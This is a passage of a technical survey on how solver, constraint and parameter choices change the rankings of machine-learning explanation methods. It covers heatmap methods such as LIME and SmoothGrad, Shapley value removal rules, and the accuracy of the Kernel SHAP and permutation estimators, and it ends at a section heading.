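# Sensitivity analysis in comparisons of explanation methods: which checks on solvers, constraints and parameters a fair comparison needs

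## What a comparison of explanation methods leaves open

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, usually together with one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the account is often a heatmap of the pixels behind a prediction. Other methods list the training examples that most affected a prediction, look for a small change to the input that would alter the decision (a counterfactual), or pick out the part of a language model that carries out a task (a circuit). Different methods often give different accounts of the same prediction, so researchers compare them, usually by reporting one score per method. A sensitivity analysis repeats the comparison under other choices that a competent researcher could have made, to see whether the conclusion changes.

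Changing one setting of an evaluation can change which explanation method scores best. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three heatmap methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. They tested faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, by replacing pixels in order of supposed importance and recording how fast the classifier's score fell. Lower numbers are better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, Saliency, the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, scored best at 20.23. Kernel SHAP, which estimates each pixel's share of the prediction from many partly masked images, scored 23.94. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 25.19. When they used blurring instead, LRP scored best at 19.31, ahead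 of Saliency at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87. Both replacements are common in published work, and a paper that used only one would have had a clear winner and no sign that the result depended on that choice.

### Two functions and their settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an explanation method as a function A(f, x, H), where f is the model, x the input and H the method's own settings, such as a patch size or a number of samples. Call its output, the explanation, e. Wickstrøm and colleagues write the evaluation as a second function:

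F(f, x, e, a, b, c) = s

The letters a, b and c stand for the settings of the test, however many there are, and s is the score. Putting the first function inside the second gives

s = F(f, x, A(f, x, H), a, b, c)

so the score depends on the settings of the method and also on the settings of the test. "Method 1 explains better than method 2" drops nearly all of this. What a single comparison supports is narrower: for this model and these inputs, with method 1 at H₁ and method 2 at H₂, and with the test at a, b and c, the average of s favours method 1.

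The number of versions grows quickly. For the digit classifier, Wickstrøm and colleagues took three options from the literature for how many pixels to replace at each step, three for what to replace them with, and two for whether to normalise the heatmap first. That makes 18 versions of one test, even with H unchanged. They call such a collection the feasible set. A plainer name is "set of defensible settings", because the settings that belong in it are those a competent researcher could have chosen before seeing the results.

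### Why a validation score rarely decides

In ordinary machine learning, an engineer choosing between two learning rates routinely trains with both, measures accuracy on labelled examples that the model has not seen, and keeps the better one. Explanation methods usually can't be tuned this way because there are no labels for the correct explanation. Nobody has a list of the pixels that the classifier really used, so researchers can't check whether noise or blurring is the right replacement, and they tend to copy the settings of earlier papers.

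Medical imaging is a partial exception. Experts sometimes outline the tumour, and a heatmap can then be scored on how well it matches the outline, but this helps less than one might hope. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) derives four versions of the ground truth from the same outline: the filled region, its boundary, a bounding box and a single point. It combines these with five families of score, each computed both on the heatmap's raw values and after applying a threshold to them. That gives forty ways to score one heatmap, although eight of them only restate eight others, because one family is another subtracted from 1. Also, the outline marks the tumour, but the classifier may be using another part of the image. If it relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of the scan, a faithful heatmap will score badly.

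Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. It has a better claim to a ground truth, because researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model on part of the data. But the standard scores take hundreds or even thousands of retrainings, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, so existing benchmarks largely keep the settings of the original papers. Wang and colleagues also found that the best settings differ across datasets and models, which makes inherited settings a poor guide.

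### Four kinds of choice

A changed result can mean different things depending on which choice produced it. The target quantity is what we want to compute, defined independently of any algorithm for computing it. Suppose it is the fastest route from home to the office at eight in the morning.

The **solver** in an explanation method is the algorithm that computes or approximates the target quantity, including its stopping rule and random seed. For example, influence functions, a family of training-data attribution methods, require multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a huge matrix. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA, a stochastic procedure, both approximate this product, so any disagreement between them is numerical error.

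This holds only if the target quantity has a single answer and the solver can reach it. Bansal and colleagues note that methods which learn a heatmap by iterative optimisation often face non-convex problems, which can have many local minima, and that users choose the stopping point by rule of thumb. Two runs can therefore settle in different minima. If one minimum is lower, the run that settled in the other failed to find the answer. If they are equally low, the target quantity has several answers, and a paper that reports only one omits the rest.

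Changing a constraint or a removal rule changes the question that an explanation answers. For example, the smallest change that would get a loan approved may differ from the smallest one that also leaves the applicant's age alone. The second may be larger without being an error. Removal rules set what replaces a feature or a model component when it is removed. How much a prediction depends on a patch of pixels, for instance, can vary with whether the patch turns black or blurry.

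Clinical trials have a formal version of this distinction. In 2021 the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued guidance telling trial planners to specify the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect in question, before they choose a method of analysis. The estimand could be a drug's effect regardless of which other medicines patients take, or its effect if no additional medicine had been available, and either may be of interest.

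A **method parameter**, a number or option inside the explanation method, can act like a solver and affect how precisely the method estimates a quantity, or act like a constraint and change which quantity it estimates. A route planner that averages over more past Mondays gets a steadier estimate of the same travel time, but one that widens the departure window from eight o'clock to the whole morning estimates a different travel time. SmoothGrad, a heatmap method, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The number of copies acts like a solver, because more copies bring the average closer to a fixed limit. The amount of noise per copy acts like a constraint, because changing it changes that limit.

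The regularisation strength in influence functions is a less obvious case. It is a small number added along the diagonal of the matrix to give it a usable inverse. This changes the inverse and therefore the target quantity, even though it looks like a numerical repair. One practical check is to keep increasing a parameter and see whether the explanations stop changing, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, describes as a way to find stable regions. This works for sample counts, but for patch size, convergence would not show which size is of interest.

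Changing a test setting leaves the explanations as they were but changes how they are scored, which may change the ranking of the methods. The switch from noise to blurring in the digit experiment was a change of this kind. A method may blank out patches to build its heatmap, and a test may blank out pixels to score that heatmap, so a paper has to record the two separately. An option that is sensible on one dataset can also be useless on another. Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that setting pixels to zero may do nothing to an image with a black background.

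### What counts as a sensitivity analysis

In the FDA guidance, a sensitivity analysis keeps the estimand fixed and varies the assumptions behind the estimate. Other analyses that explore the data are "supplementary" and generally carry less weight. By that standard, only varying the solver, or method parameters that act like a solver, would count as sensitivity analysis. Comparisons of explanation methods need a broader definition, because a claim such as "explains better" is seldom tied to a specific removal rule. The distinction still matters when a ranking reverses, because a reversal under another solver means at least one of the numbers was wrong, while under another removal rule both may be right and the claim too broad.

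In psychology, running an analysis over every reasonable set of choices is called multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for choices in data processing, and *IPMAN* (2026) quotes their definition. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts the criticism that a political-science study overstated uncertainty by including 3.6 billion combinations of choices, most of them inferior. Including many bad settings can make any ranking look fragile.

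Several other practices resemble sensitivity analysis. An ablation study disables a component of a method to learn what it contributes, and doesn't need a competing method. Tuning may involve the same runs as a sensitivity analysis, but it keeps only the best setting, while a sensitivity analysis also reports the rest. Tuning can also make a comparison unfair. If one method gets fifty trial settings and its rival gets only the defaults, the first may win because of its larger tuning budget, meaning the number of settings tried or the compute spent on the search.

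The FDA guidance advises against changing several things at once because the cause of a difference is then hard to find, but varying one setting at a time can mislead when settings interact. TRAK, a training-data attribution method, compresses gradients to a chosen number of dimensions, and its scores had puzzlingly fallen when that number rose. Wang and colleagues found that the regularisation was too weak for the larger number of dimensions. Once they tuned it, more dimensions gave better scores. Varying only the number of dimensions would have suggested that more dimensions made the scores worse. It seems best to vary one setting at a time first, then test combinations of the pairs that theory or experience suggests will interact.

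Error bars over random seeds are the most common substitute for a sensitivity analysis, but they can miss almost all the variation in the results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, under thousands of combinations of seven analytic choices, and summarised each circuit in a short standard statement of where in the model the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads. Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the seed fixed lowered that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it by almost 14. This is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and its seed only selected which prompts to use, so the exact ratio between the two effects may not carry over. However, Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern in heatmaps, where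 changing the seed moved average scores far less than changing other settings did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that explanations are statistical estimates, and that their uncertainty doesn't come only from having a finite sample of inputs.

The most confusing term is "sensitivity", which can refer to changes in the input or in the method's settings. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "robustness" and "sensitivity" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, as is common in the field. Input robustness compares A(f, x, H) with A(f, x′, H) for a nearby input x′. Sensitivity to the method's settings compares A(f, x, H) with A(f, x, H′). A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Doing well on both proves little, since a program that returned the same heatmap for every image and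 setting would pass.

### Measuring whether a ranking holds

Ranking stability is how far the order of the compared methods stays the same across settings. The usual measures are two rank correlations, both of which run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Take four invented methods, P, Q, R and S, under three settings of a test where high scores are good:

| Method | Setting 1 | Rank | Setting 2 | Rank | Setting 3 | Rank |
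|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | 1 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Q | 0.58 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.28 | 2 |
| R | 0.55 | 3 | 0.57 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 |
| S | 0.41 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.11 | 4 |
| Mean | 0.54 | | 0.54 | | 0.24 | |

Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each method's ranks under two settings. With n methods and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Between settings 1 and 2 the differences are −2, 1, 1 and 0, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Kendall's τ subtracts the number of method pairs that change order between the settings from the number that keep it, then divides by the total number of pairs. Of the six pairs here, P–Q and P–R change order and the other four keep it, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

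The mean score is 0.54 under both settings and no score changes by more than 0.08, but the top-ranked method drops to third place. Between settings 1 and 3, every score falls by 0.30, but the ranking stays the same (ρ = τ = 1). A table of averages would therefore show the drop of 0.30, which doesn't affect the ranking, but not the change of winner in the first case.

In the digit experiment, switching from noise to blurring barely changed the mean score of the three methods, from 23.12 to 22.38, but it changed their order (τ between the two orders is −0.33). Under another combination of settings that Wickstrøm and colleagues report, all three scores roughly halved and the order stayed the same.

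With only four methods, some rank correlation can easily arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 give a τ of 0.33 or more against any fixed order, so a random order would agree with it at least as well as settings 1 and 2 agree with each other more than a third of the time. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences between methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one change of settings in the same study kept the three methods in the same order, which gives a perfect correlation, but shrank the gap between first and last from 4.68 points to only 0.72.

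Averages over inputs can also hide instability. If a method scores 0.9 on one image and 0.1 on another, and a new setting swaps the two scores, the mean stays the same even though both explanations have changed. Bansal and colleagues found that the dataset averages papers usually report do not reflect how much individual explanations vary. Pooling datasets causes a related problem, because the pooled correlation can reflect which datasets are easy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) therefore also ranks its four methods within each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, then averages the correlations. Its agreement with established measures differs when computed this way, which matters because someone choosing an explanation method chooses within one such combination.

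## Image heatmaps when one setting of the method changes

Bansal and colleagues carried out one of the first systematic studies of how image heatmaps depend on the explanation method's settings. They kept the classifier and the image fixed, varied one setting at a time, and measured how much the heatmap and its scores changed.

### Four methods and their settings

For SmoothGrad, the user sets the number of noisy copies (50 by default) and the amount of noise.

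The sliding patch method covers one square of the image with grey and records how far the predicted probability falls. It repeats this across the whole image, moving the square a few pixels each time. The heatmap shows the drop at each position. The main setting is the side length of the square.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and hides random sets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's weight in this linear model is its importance. The user chooses the number of superpixels, the number of masked images and the random seed.

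Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small region whose blurring destroys the prediction. It gives every pixel a mask value m between 0 (untouched) and 1 (fully blurred), and uses gradient descent to minimise

f(x blurred according to m) + λ₁ × (sum of m) + λ₂ × (roughness of m)

The first term rewards masks that lower the class score, the second keeps the mask small and the third keeps it smooth. The user chooses the blur radius, the two weights and the number of steps, which is 300 by default. The original version starts from a circular mask, but many users start from a random one, which makes the random seed another setting.

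Seeds, sample counts and step counts are solver settings. Patch size and the number of superpixels change the target quantity, and the blur radius is part of the removal rule.

### What moved, and by how much

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were ordinary convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but underwent adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small pixel changes meant to fool it. This training lowered their accuracy, from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50 on the full validation set.

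The study measured how similar two heatmaps were using the rank correlation of their pixels, the correlation of their edge patterns, and SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Two different heatmaps can be equally good, so the study also scored the quality of each one in three ways. Localisation error measures how badly the heatmap marks the main object. Deletion blanks out pixels from most to least important, and insertion adds them to a blank image in the same order. A good heatmap has low localisation error and deletion scores and a high insertion score.

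These are some of the results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The number after ± is the standard deviation of each image's score across the settings, averaged over all images.

| Method and setting varied | SSIM | Localisation error | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Sliding patch, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
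| LIME, seed | 0.56 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 0.72 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Changing the patch size by one pixel leaves the heatmap almost the same, but the localisation error still changes. Bansal and colleagues report this change as about 10% of the mean. Their table implies more, since a deviation of 0.12 is about 25% of a mean of 0.46, and the figure for GoogLeNet is 26%. The 10% is probably the absolute deviation, which is close to 0.1 for both ordinary networks. For the adversarially trained networks, the table gives 12% and 18% of the mean. Insertion scores changed by only about 4% on the ordinary networks, so sliding patch would have seemed quite stable if insertion were the only metric reported.

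A small experiment with tennis balls shows that the right patch size depends on the size of the object. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because they hid too little of the ball to change the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Choosing a good patch size therefore requires knowing the size of the evidence, which the heatmap is partly meant to show.

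### Seeds against other settings

Bansal and colleagues compared settings by averaging the scores over the whole dataset for each value of a setting and taking the standard deviation of those averages. For LIME's insertion scores, this standard deviation was 130.5 times as high when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the seed. Error bars over LIME seeds alone would therefore miss nearly all of this variation. For Meaningful Perturbation, the standard deviation was 74 times as high for the number of steps as for the seed, and 16.6 times as high for the blur radius as for the seed.

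Some of this gap comes from averaging. A new seed changes the localisation error of a single LIME heatmap by 0.16 on average, which is more than half the mean error. But the error rises for some images and falls for others, and averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent changes by a factor of √1735 ≈ 42. Changing the number of superpixels can shift the error in the same direction for many images, and averaging doesn't remove a shared shift. If each setting shifted the error equally for every image, the ratio of 130.5 would be only about 3 for a single image, and the 74 for Meaningful Perturbation would be a little under 2. The true ratios for single images are probably higher, because the effects of these settings also differ between images and partly cancel in the average.

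The seed hardly matters for a ranking based on dataset averages, but it can matter a lot to a doctor looking at the heatmap of one scan.

The ratios also depend on how widely one varies each setting. The step counts ran from 10 to 450, but few people would stop a run after 10 steps when the default is 300. Leaving out that value might lower the ratio of 74 considerably. For example, widening the range of patch sizes from 52–54 to 5–53 pixels raised the deviation in localisation error from 0.12 to 0.28.

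The two large ratios also mean different things. The ratio of 130.5 comes from asking about different regions, since more superpixels make each region smaller, while the ratio of 74 comes from stopping the solver at different points.

### Where the optimiser stops

Meaningful Perturbation can make two classifiers look alike or different depending on when it stops. It settled within about 10 steps on the adversarially trained networks but often didn't settle on the ordinary ResNet-50. For one photograph of a studio couch, the mask looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449.

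At step 409, both heatmaps look tidy, so the ordinary network doesn't seem to rely on more scattered evidence than the adversarially trained one. Forty steps later it does seem to, although neither classifier has changed. The blur radius creates a similar problem, because a larger radius made heatmaps noisier for the ordinary ResNet-50 but smoother for the adversarially trained one. Bansal and colleagues show with examples that such changes can reverse a conclusion, but they didn't count how often this happens.

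*FAME* (2026) presents another iterative heatmap method. Its heatmaps settled between roughly 75 and 200 steps, and going beyond 300 mainly added background. This is a judgement from looking at example images, but it suggests that running a method for longer is not a safe default.

The method in *Extremal Contours* (2025) instead stops when the loss hasn't fallen for a set number of steps. This rule adapts to each image but adds a new setting, the number of steps to wait. That setting could matter for the couch photograph, where the loss for the ordinary network rose and fell repeatedly.

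The weight λ₁ poses a different problem, because it determines the size of the mask but users can't tell from its value what size to expect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the successor to Meaningful Perturbation avoids this by fixing the mask's area and searching for the best mask of that area. Researchers must still choose the area, but they can state it plainly and use the same area for two methods.

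### Whether rankings change too

Bansal and colleagues didn't report whether one method overtook another, but their table implies that this happened at least once. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, sliding patch had an average insertion score of 0.470 with patches of 52 to 54 pixels, ahead of LIME at 0.455. Its average over patches of 5 to 53 pixels was 0.449, so it must have scored below LIME for at least one patch size in that range.

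They also varied only one setting at a time, so they couldn't detect interactions between settings. Follow-up work was slow. *Unifying VXAI* lists sensitivity to settings as an evaluation measure, but the six papers it cites for this measure all date from 2019 to 2021.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split LIME, RISE and three other methods into interchangeable parts: how to cut up the image, which segments to hide, how many masked images to use, and which formula turns the outputs into importance scores. They then tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 images and three convolutional networks. The formula is usually what distinguishes one named method from another, but it had little effect overall, much less than how they cut up the image.

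Changing the number of masked images could reverse a ranking. RISE's formula rates a segment by the classifier's average output when that segment is visible. With 50 randomly masked images, RISE's formula scored 16.0 and LIME's scored 6.8, where higher is better. With 400 images, LIME's formula scored higher, at 24.1 to 22.9, and with several thousand the two scores were almost equal, at 25.8 and 25.6.

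LIME probably did poorly at first because its linear model had to estimate 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 segments plus a constant, from only 50 examples. That left no extra examples to average out the noise. The first comparison mostly showed that LIME needed more samples, although on its own it would have made RISE a clear winner.

How much heatmaps vary between random seeds also depends on the other settings. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. When they divided the page with Quickshift, a standard superpixel algorithm, the rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43. With a four-by-four grid it was 0.98, largely because LIME had to estimate weights for far fewer regions.

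The fill that LIME uses for hidden superpixels may also matter. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) kept the superpixels fixed and ran LIME and two variants that alter the image differently ten times each. It measured how well each method's runs agreed on the ten strongest superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain LIME scored 0.889, and the variants scored 0.852 and 0.723. Error bars over seeds at one setting are therefore a poor guide to the error bars at another.

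In the document experiment, the choice of regions also changed what a user would learn about the classifier. Average insertion scores ranged from 0.08 with Quickshift to 0.76 with a box around each piece of text. Changing the regions also changes the test, which reveals the page region by region, so these scores should be compared with care.

Many of the pages have printed identification codes, which let a classifier predict the document type without using anything else on the page. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages and found 15 where LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the superpixel algorithm that Bansal and colleagues used, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39, so an auditor using SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut. However, choosing pages by the text-box result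 favours text boxes, because it excludes any page where the code ranked high only with SLIC.

### Vision transformers

All of these sweeps used convolutional networks. Many current image classifiers are instead vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven models from the transformer family. It ranked the methods by how often the hottest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.35. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, ranked first on the convolutional network and last on one of the transformers.

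This is good evidence that a ranking from one architecture may not hold on another. But Nishankar and colleagues used a single seed and didn't vary the methods' settings, so their results don't show whether rankings on transformers change with those settings. That question still seems largely open.

One of their checks suggests that the software and the choice of layer may affect a method's rank. On a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, they measured how much each heatmap changed when the image changed slightly, with lower scores being better. Grad-CAM scored 1.94, ninth of the 13 methods. With their own minimal implementation, on 100 images instead of 1,000, it scored 0.27. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. If the other scores stayed the same, Grad-CAM would move up to third.

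## Shapley values: one formula, several quantities and many estimators

The heatmap studies showed that explanations change with their settings, but they rarely showed which version was right, because most heatmap methods have no exact value to check against. Shapley values, the basis of the widely used SHAP family of explanation methods, have an exact formula, so researchers can measure how far an estimate is from its target. But the formula leaves one choice open, so two programs that both report "SHAP values" may be estimating different quantities.

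### The formula

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. With n employees in the full set N, the Shapley value of employee i is

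φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the rise in profit when i joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if everyone arrives in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that i adds on arrival. The values of all employees sum to v(N) − v(∅), the profit of the full company minus that of an empty one.

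To explain a prediction, we replace the employees with features and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so we need a removal rule to fill them in before we can apply the formula.

### Two removal rules

The simplest rule replaces missing features with fixed baseline values, such as zero. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. With a baseline of zero, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

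Most researchers instead average the output over many replacement values. The marginal rule draws values for the missing features from the data without regard to the known features, while the conditional rule draws them only from cases that match the known features.

Take a model that outputs x₁, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input (1, 1), the two rules give:

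| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The conditional rule uses the fact that x₁ must then also be 1, and the marginal rule ignores it.

Two features can be added in two orders. Under the marginal rule, x₁ contributes 0.5 in both orders and x₂ contributes nothing, so the attributions are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each feature gets 0.25 on average. The attributions differ because the rules differ, not because of numerical error.

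### Which rule is right?

Supporters of the marginal rule object that the conditional rule gives credit to x₂, which the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicts mortality without using body mass index (BMI). Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI high importance because it correlates with features the model does use, such as arm circumference. Someone debugging the model could waste a lot of time on BMI. Another argument for the marginal rule is causal, since drawing x₁ without regard to x₂ is equivalent to intervening on one model input and leaving the other alone. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) builds on this argument and concludes that nobody should use the conditional rule when features are correlated.

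Supporters of the conditional rule reply that the marginal rule tests the model on impossible inputs. In the example, it uses the model's output at (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, so that output may be an accident of training. The models x₁, x₂ and x₁ × x₂ give the same output on every case in the data, but their marginal attributions are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The conditional rule gives (0.25, 0.25) for all three, and it can also help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features.

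*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that each rule has a practical drawback. The marginal rule evaluates the model on inputs unlike its training data, and the conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related.

That further model can be hard to check. If someone is 5.879 feet tall, the data may contain nobody else of exactly that height, so researchers have to model the missing values. Except with synthetic data, they don't know the true averages to compare the model with.

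The two sides are mostly asking different questions. The marginal rule suits someone who wants to know whether editing only one field would change the output, while the conditional rule suits someone who wants to know how much a feature tells them about the prediction. The causal argument shows that the marginal rule describes interventions on the model's inputs, but not that everyone should be asking about those interventions. Chen and colleagues recommend each rule for its own purpose, which seems right.

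A paper still has to state which version it is estimating. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the conditional version and then approximated it with the marginal rule. Under the conditional definition, the marginal answer of 0.5 for x₁ is off by 0.25. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the conditional rule throughout, and observes that baseline and marginal values have historically been easier to use because they need no significant changes to the model. Some papers may therefore have used the marginal rule for convenience.

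### The background data

The marginal rule takes its replacement values from background data, usually a sample of training or test rows. The result is the average of the attributions computed with each row as a fixed baseline. In the two-feature example, the row (0, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 1, and the row (1, 1) gives it 0. The attribution of x₁ is therefore the share of background rows in which x₁ is 0. That share has a standard deviation of about 0.16 around the true value of 0.5 with 10 random rows, and 0.05 with 100 rows. An exact algorithm can't remove this error, because its values are exact only for the rows in the sample.

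The number of rows therefore acts like a solver setting, while the population they come from acts like a constraint. Comparing an older man's predicted mortality with that of other older men answers a different question from comparing it with everyone's. Chen and colleagues advise choosing rows at random if there are many, and using clustering to cover the data if there are few.

### Kernel SHAP as a regression

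With 30 features there are more than a billion sets to evaluate, so most users settle for an estimate. Kernel SHAP relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write it as approximating v(S) by a constant β₀ plus one coefficient βᵢ for each known feature. The coefficients minimise

Σ w(S) × (β₀ + Σ βᵢ − v(S))²

The outer sum runs over every set S except the empty and full ones, and the inner sum runs over the features in S. The weight is w(S) = (n − 1) / (C × |S| × (n − |S|)), where C is the number of sets of the same size as S. β₀ must equal v(∅), and the other coefficients must sum to v(N) − v(∅). The solution is exactly the Shapley values.

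In the example, only the sets {x₁} and {x₂} remain, each with a weight of ½. Under the conditional rule, the expression to minimize is ½(β₁ − 0.5)² + ½(β₂ − 0.5)². Without the sum constraint, both coefficients would be 0.5. But they must sum to 0.5, so the best solution is 0.25 each.

Kernel SHAP samples the sets, favouring those with high weights, and solves the regression on the sample. It enforces the sum constraint exactly, so the attributions add up correctly even when each one is badly wrong, and checking the total can't show whether the sample was large enough.

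### Permutation sampling and exact values for trees

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition as an average over feature orders. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over many orders. By construction, the attributions sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.

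Decision trees allow an exact calculation because whether an input reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to that leaf. Interventional Tree SHAP uses this to compute exact marginal values, even for large ensembles, in time proportional to the size of the model and the number of background rows.

Path-dependent Tree SHAP has a similar name but approximates the conditional rule. When the tree tests a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. In the two-feature example, the tree would test only x₁. With only x₂ known, the algorithm would follow both branches and get 0.5, while the true conditional value is 1. It would attribute 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, instead of 0.25 to each. The algorithm uses no random sampling, so every run would give the same wrong answer and error bars over seeds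 would be zero.

### Error against sample count

Chen and colleagues tested the sampling methods on tree models, using a single baseline row so that exact values were available. The table shows the mean squared error, which is the sum of the bias and variance they report, for a mortality model with 79 features. "Paired" means that whenever the method samples a set of features, it also evaluates the set of all the others.

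| Samples | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP, paired | Permutation | Permutation, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.420 | 0.062 | 0.311 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 0.172 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.0021 | 0.016 | 0.0028 |
| 100,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

Using a hundred times as many samples cut the squared error to roughly a hundredth, so a typical deviation fell to about a tenth. Pairing cut the squared error by a factor of five to eight, far more than switching between the two methods did. A comparison of paired Kernel SHAP with unpaired permutation sampling would therefore show a large advantage for Kernel SHAP, nearly all of it due to pairing.

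*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps. Any v is the sum of an odd part, half the difference between v(S) and the value of the complementary set, and an even part, half the sum of those two values. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values. Pairing separates the two parts in the regression, so the even part no longer adds noise.

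Covert and Lee found that unpaired Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same error on four datasets. Their provably unbiased version, even with pairing, needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as ordinary paired Kernel SHAP, whose bias was negligible.

Which estimator is more accurate can also depend on the number of samples. On a model with 280 features that predicts comments on blog posts, Chen and colleagues tested an adaptive form of permutation sampling, which spends more samples on features whose contributions vary most. At 5,000 samples its squared error was about 2,560, against 1,810 for paired Kernel SHAP. At 10,000 samples it had the lower error, 700 against 830. With only 500 samples, the error of paired Kernel SHAP was about 550 million, likely because 250 pairs can't determine 280 unknowns. LIME did poorly in a similar situation,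 with 50 masked images for 50 unknowns.

The software version also matters, so two papers that both report using "Kernel SHAP" could differ in accuracy by more than a factor of two. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared plain Kernel SHAP, the optimised version in the SHAP software library, and their own Leverage SHAP, which samples every set size equally often. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with ten samples per feature, the median squared error relative to the true values was 0.088 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.016 for the optimised version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 30%, 13% and 10% of the overall size of the attributions.

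Theory gives only rough guidance on how many samples to take. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, sample sizes that grow as n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP are sufficient. These rates omit constant factors, so users still need to measure the error on their own model.

Newer estimators are more accurate, but the best one depends on the problem. Fumagalli and colleagues tested 11 estimators on eight problems with about 100 evaluations per feature. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, had the best average rank but the lowest error on only four of the eight problems. Another, FFD-RD, had the lowest error on a cancer dataset but ranked ninth on a text classifier.

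### Telling estimation error from a different target

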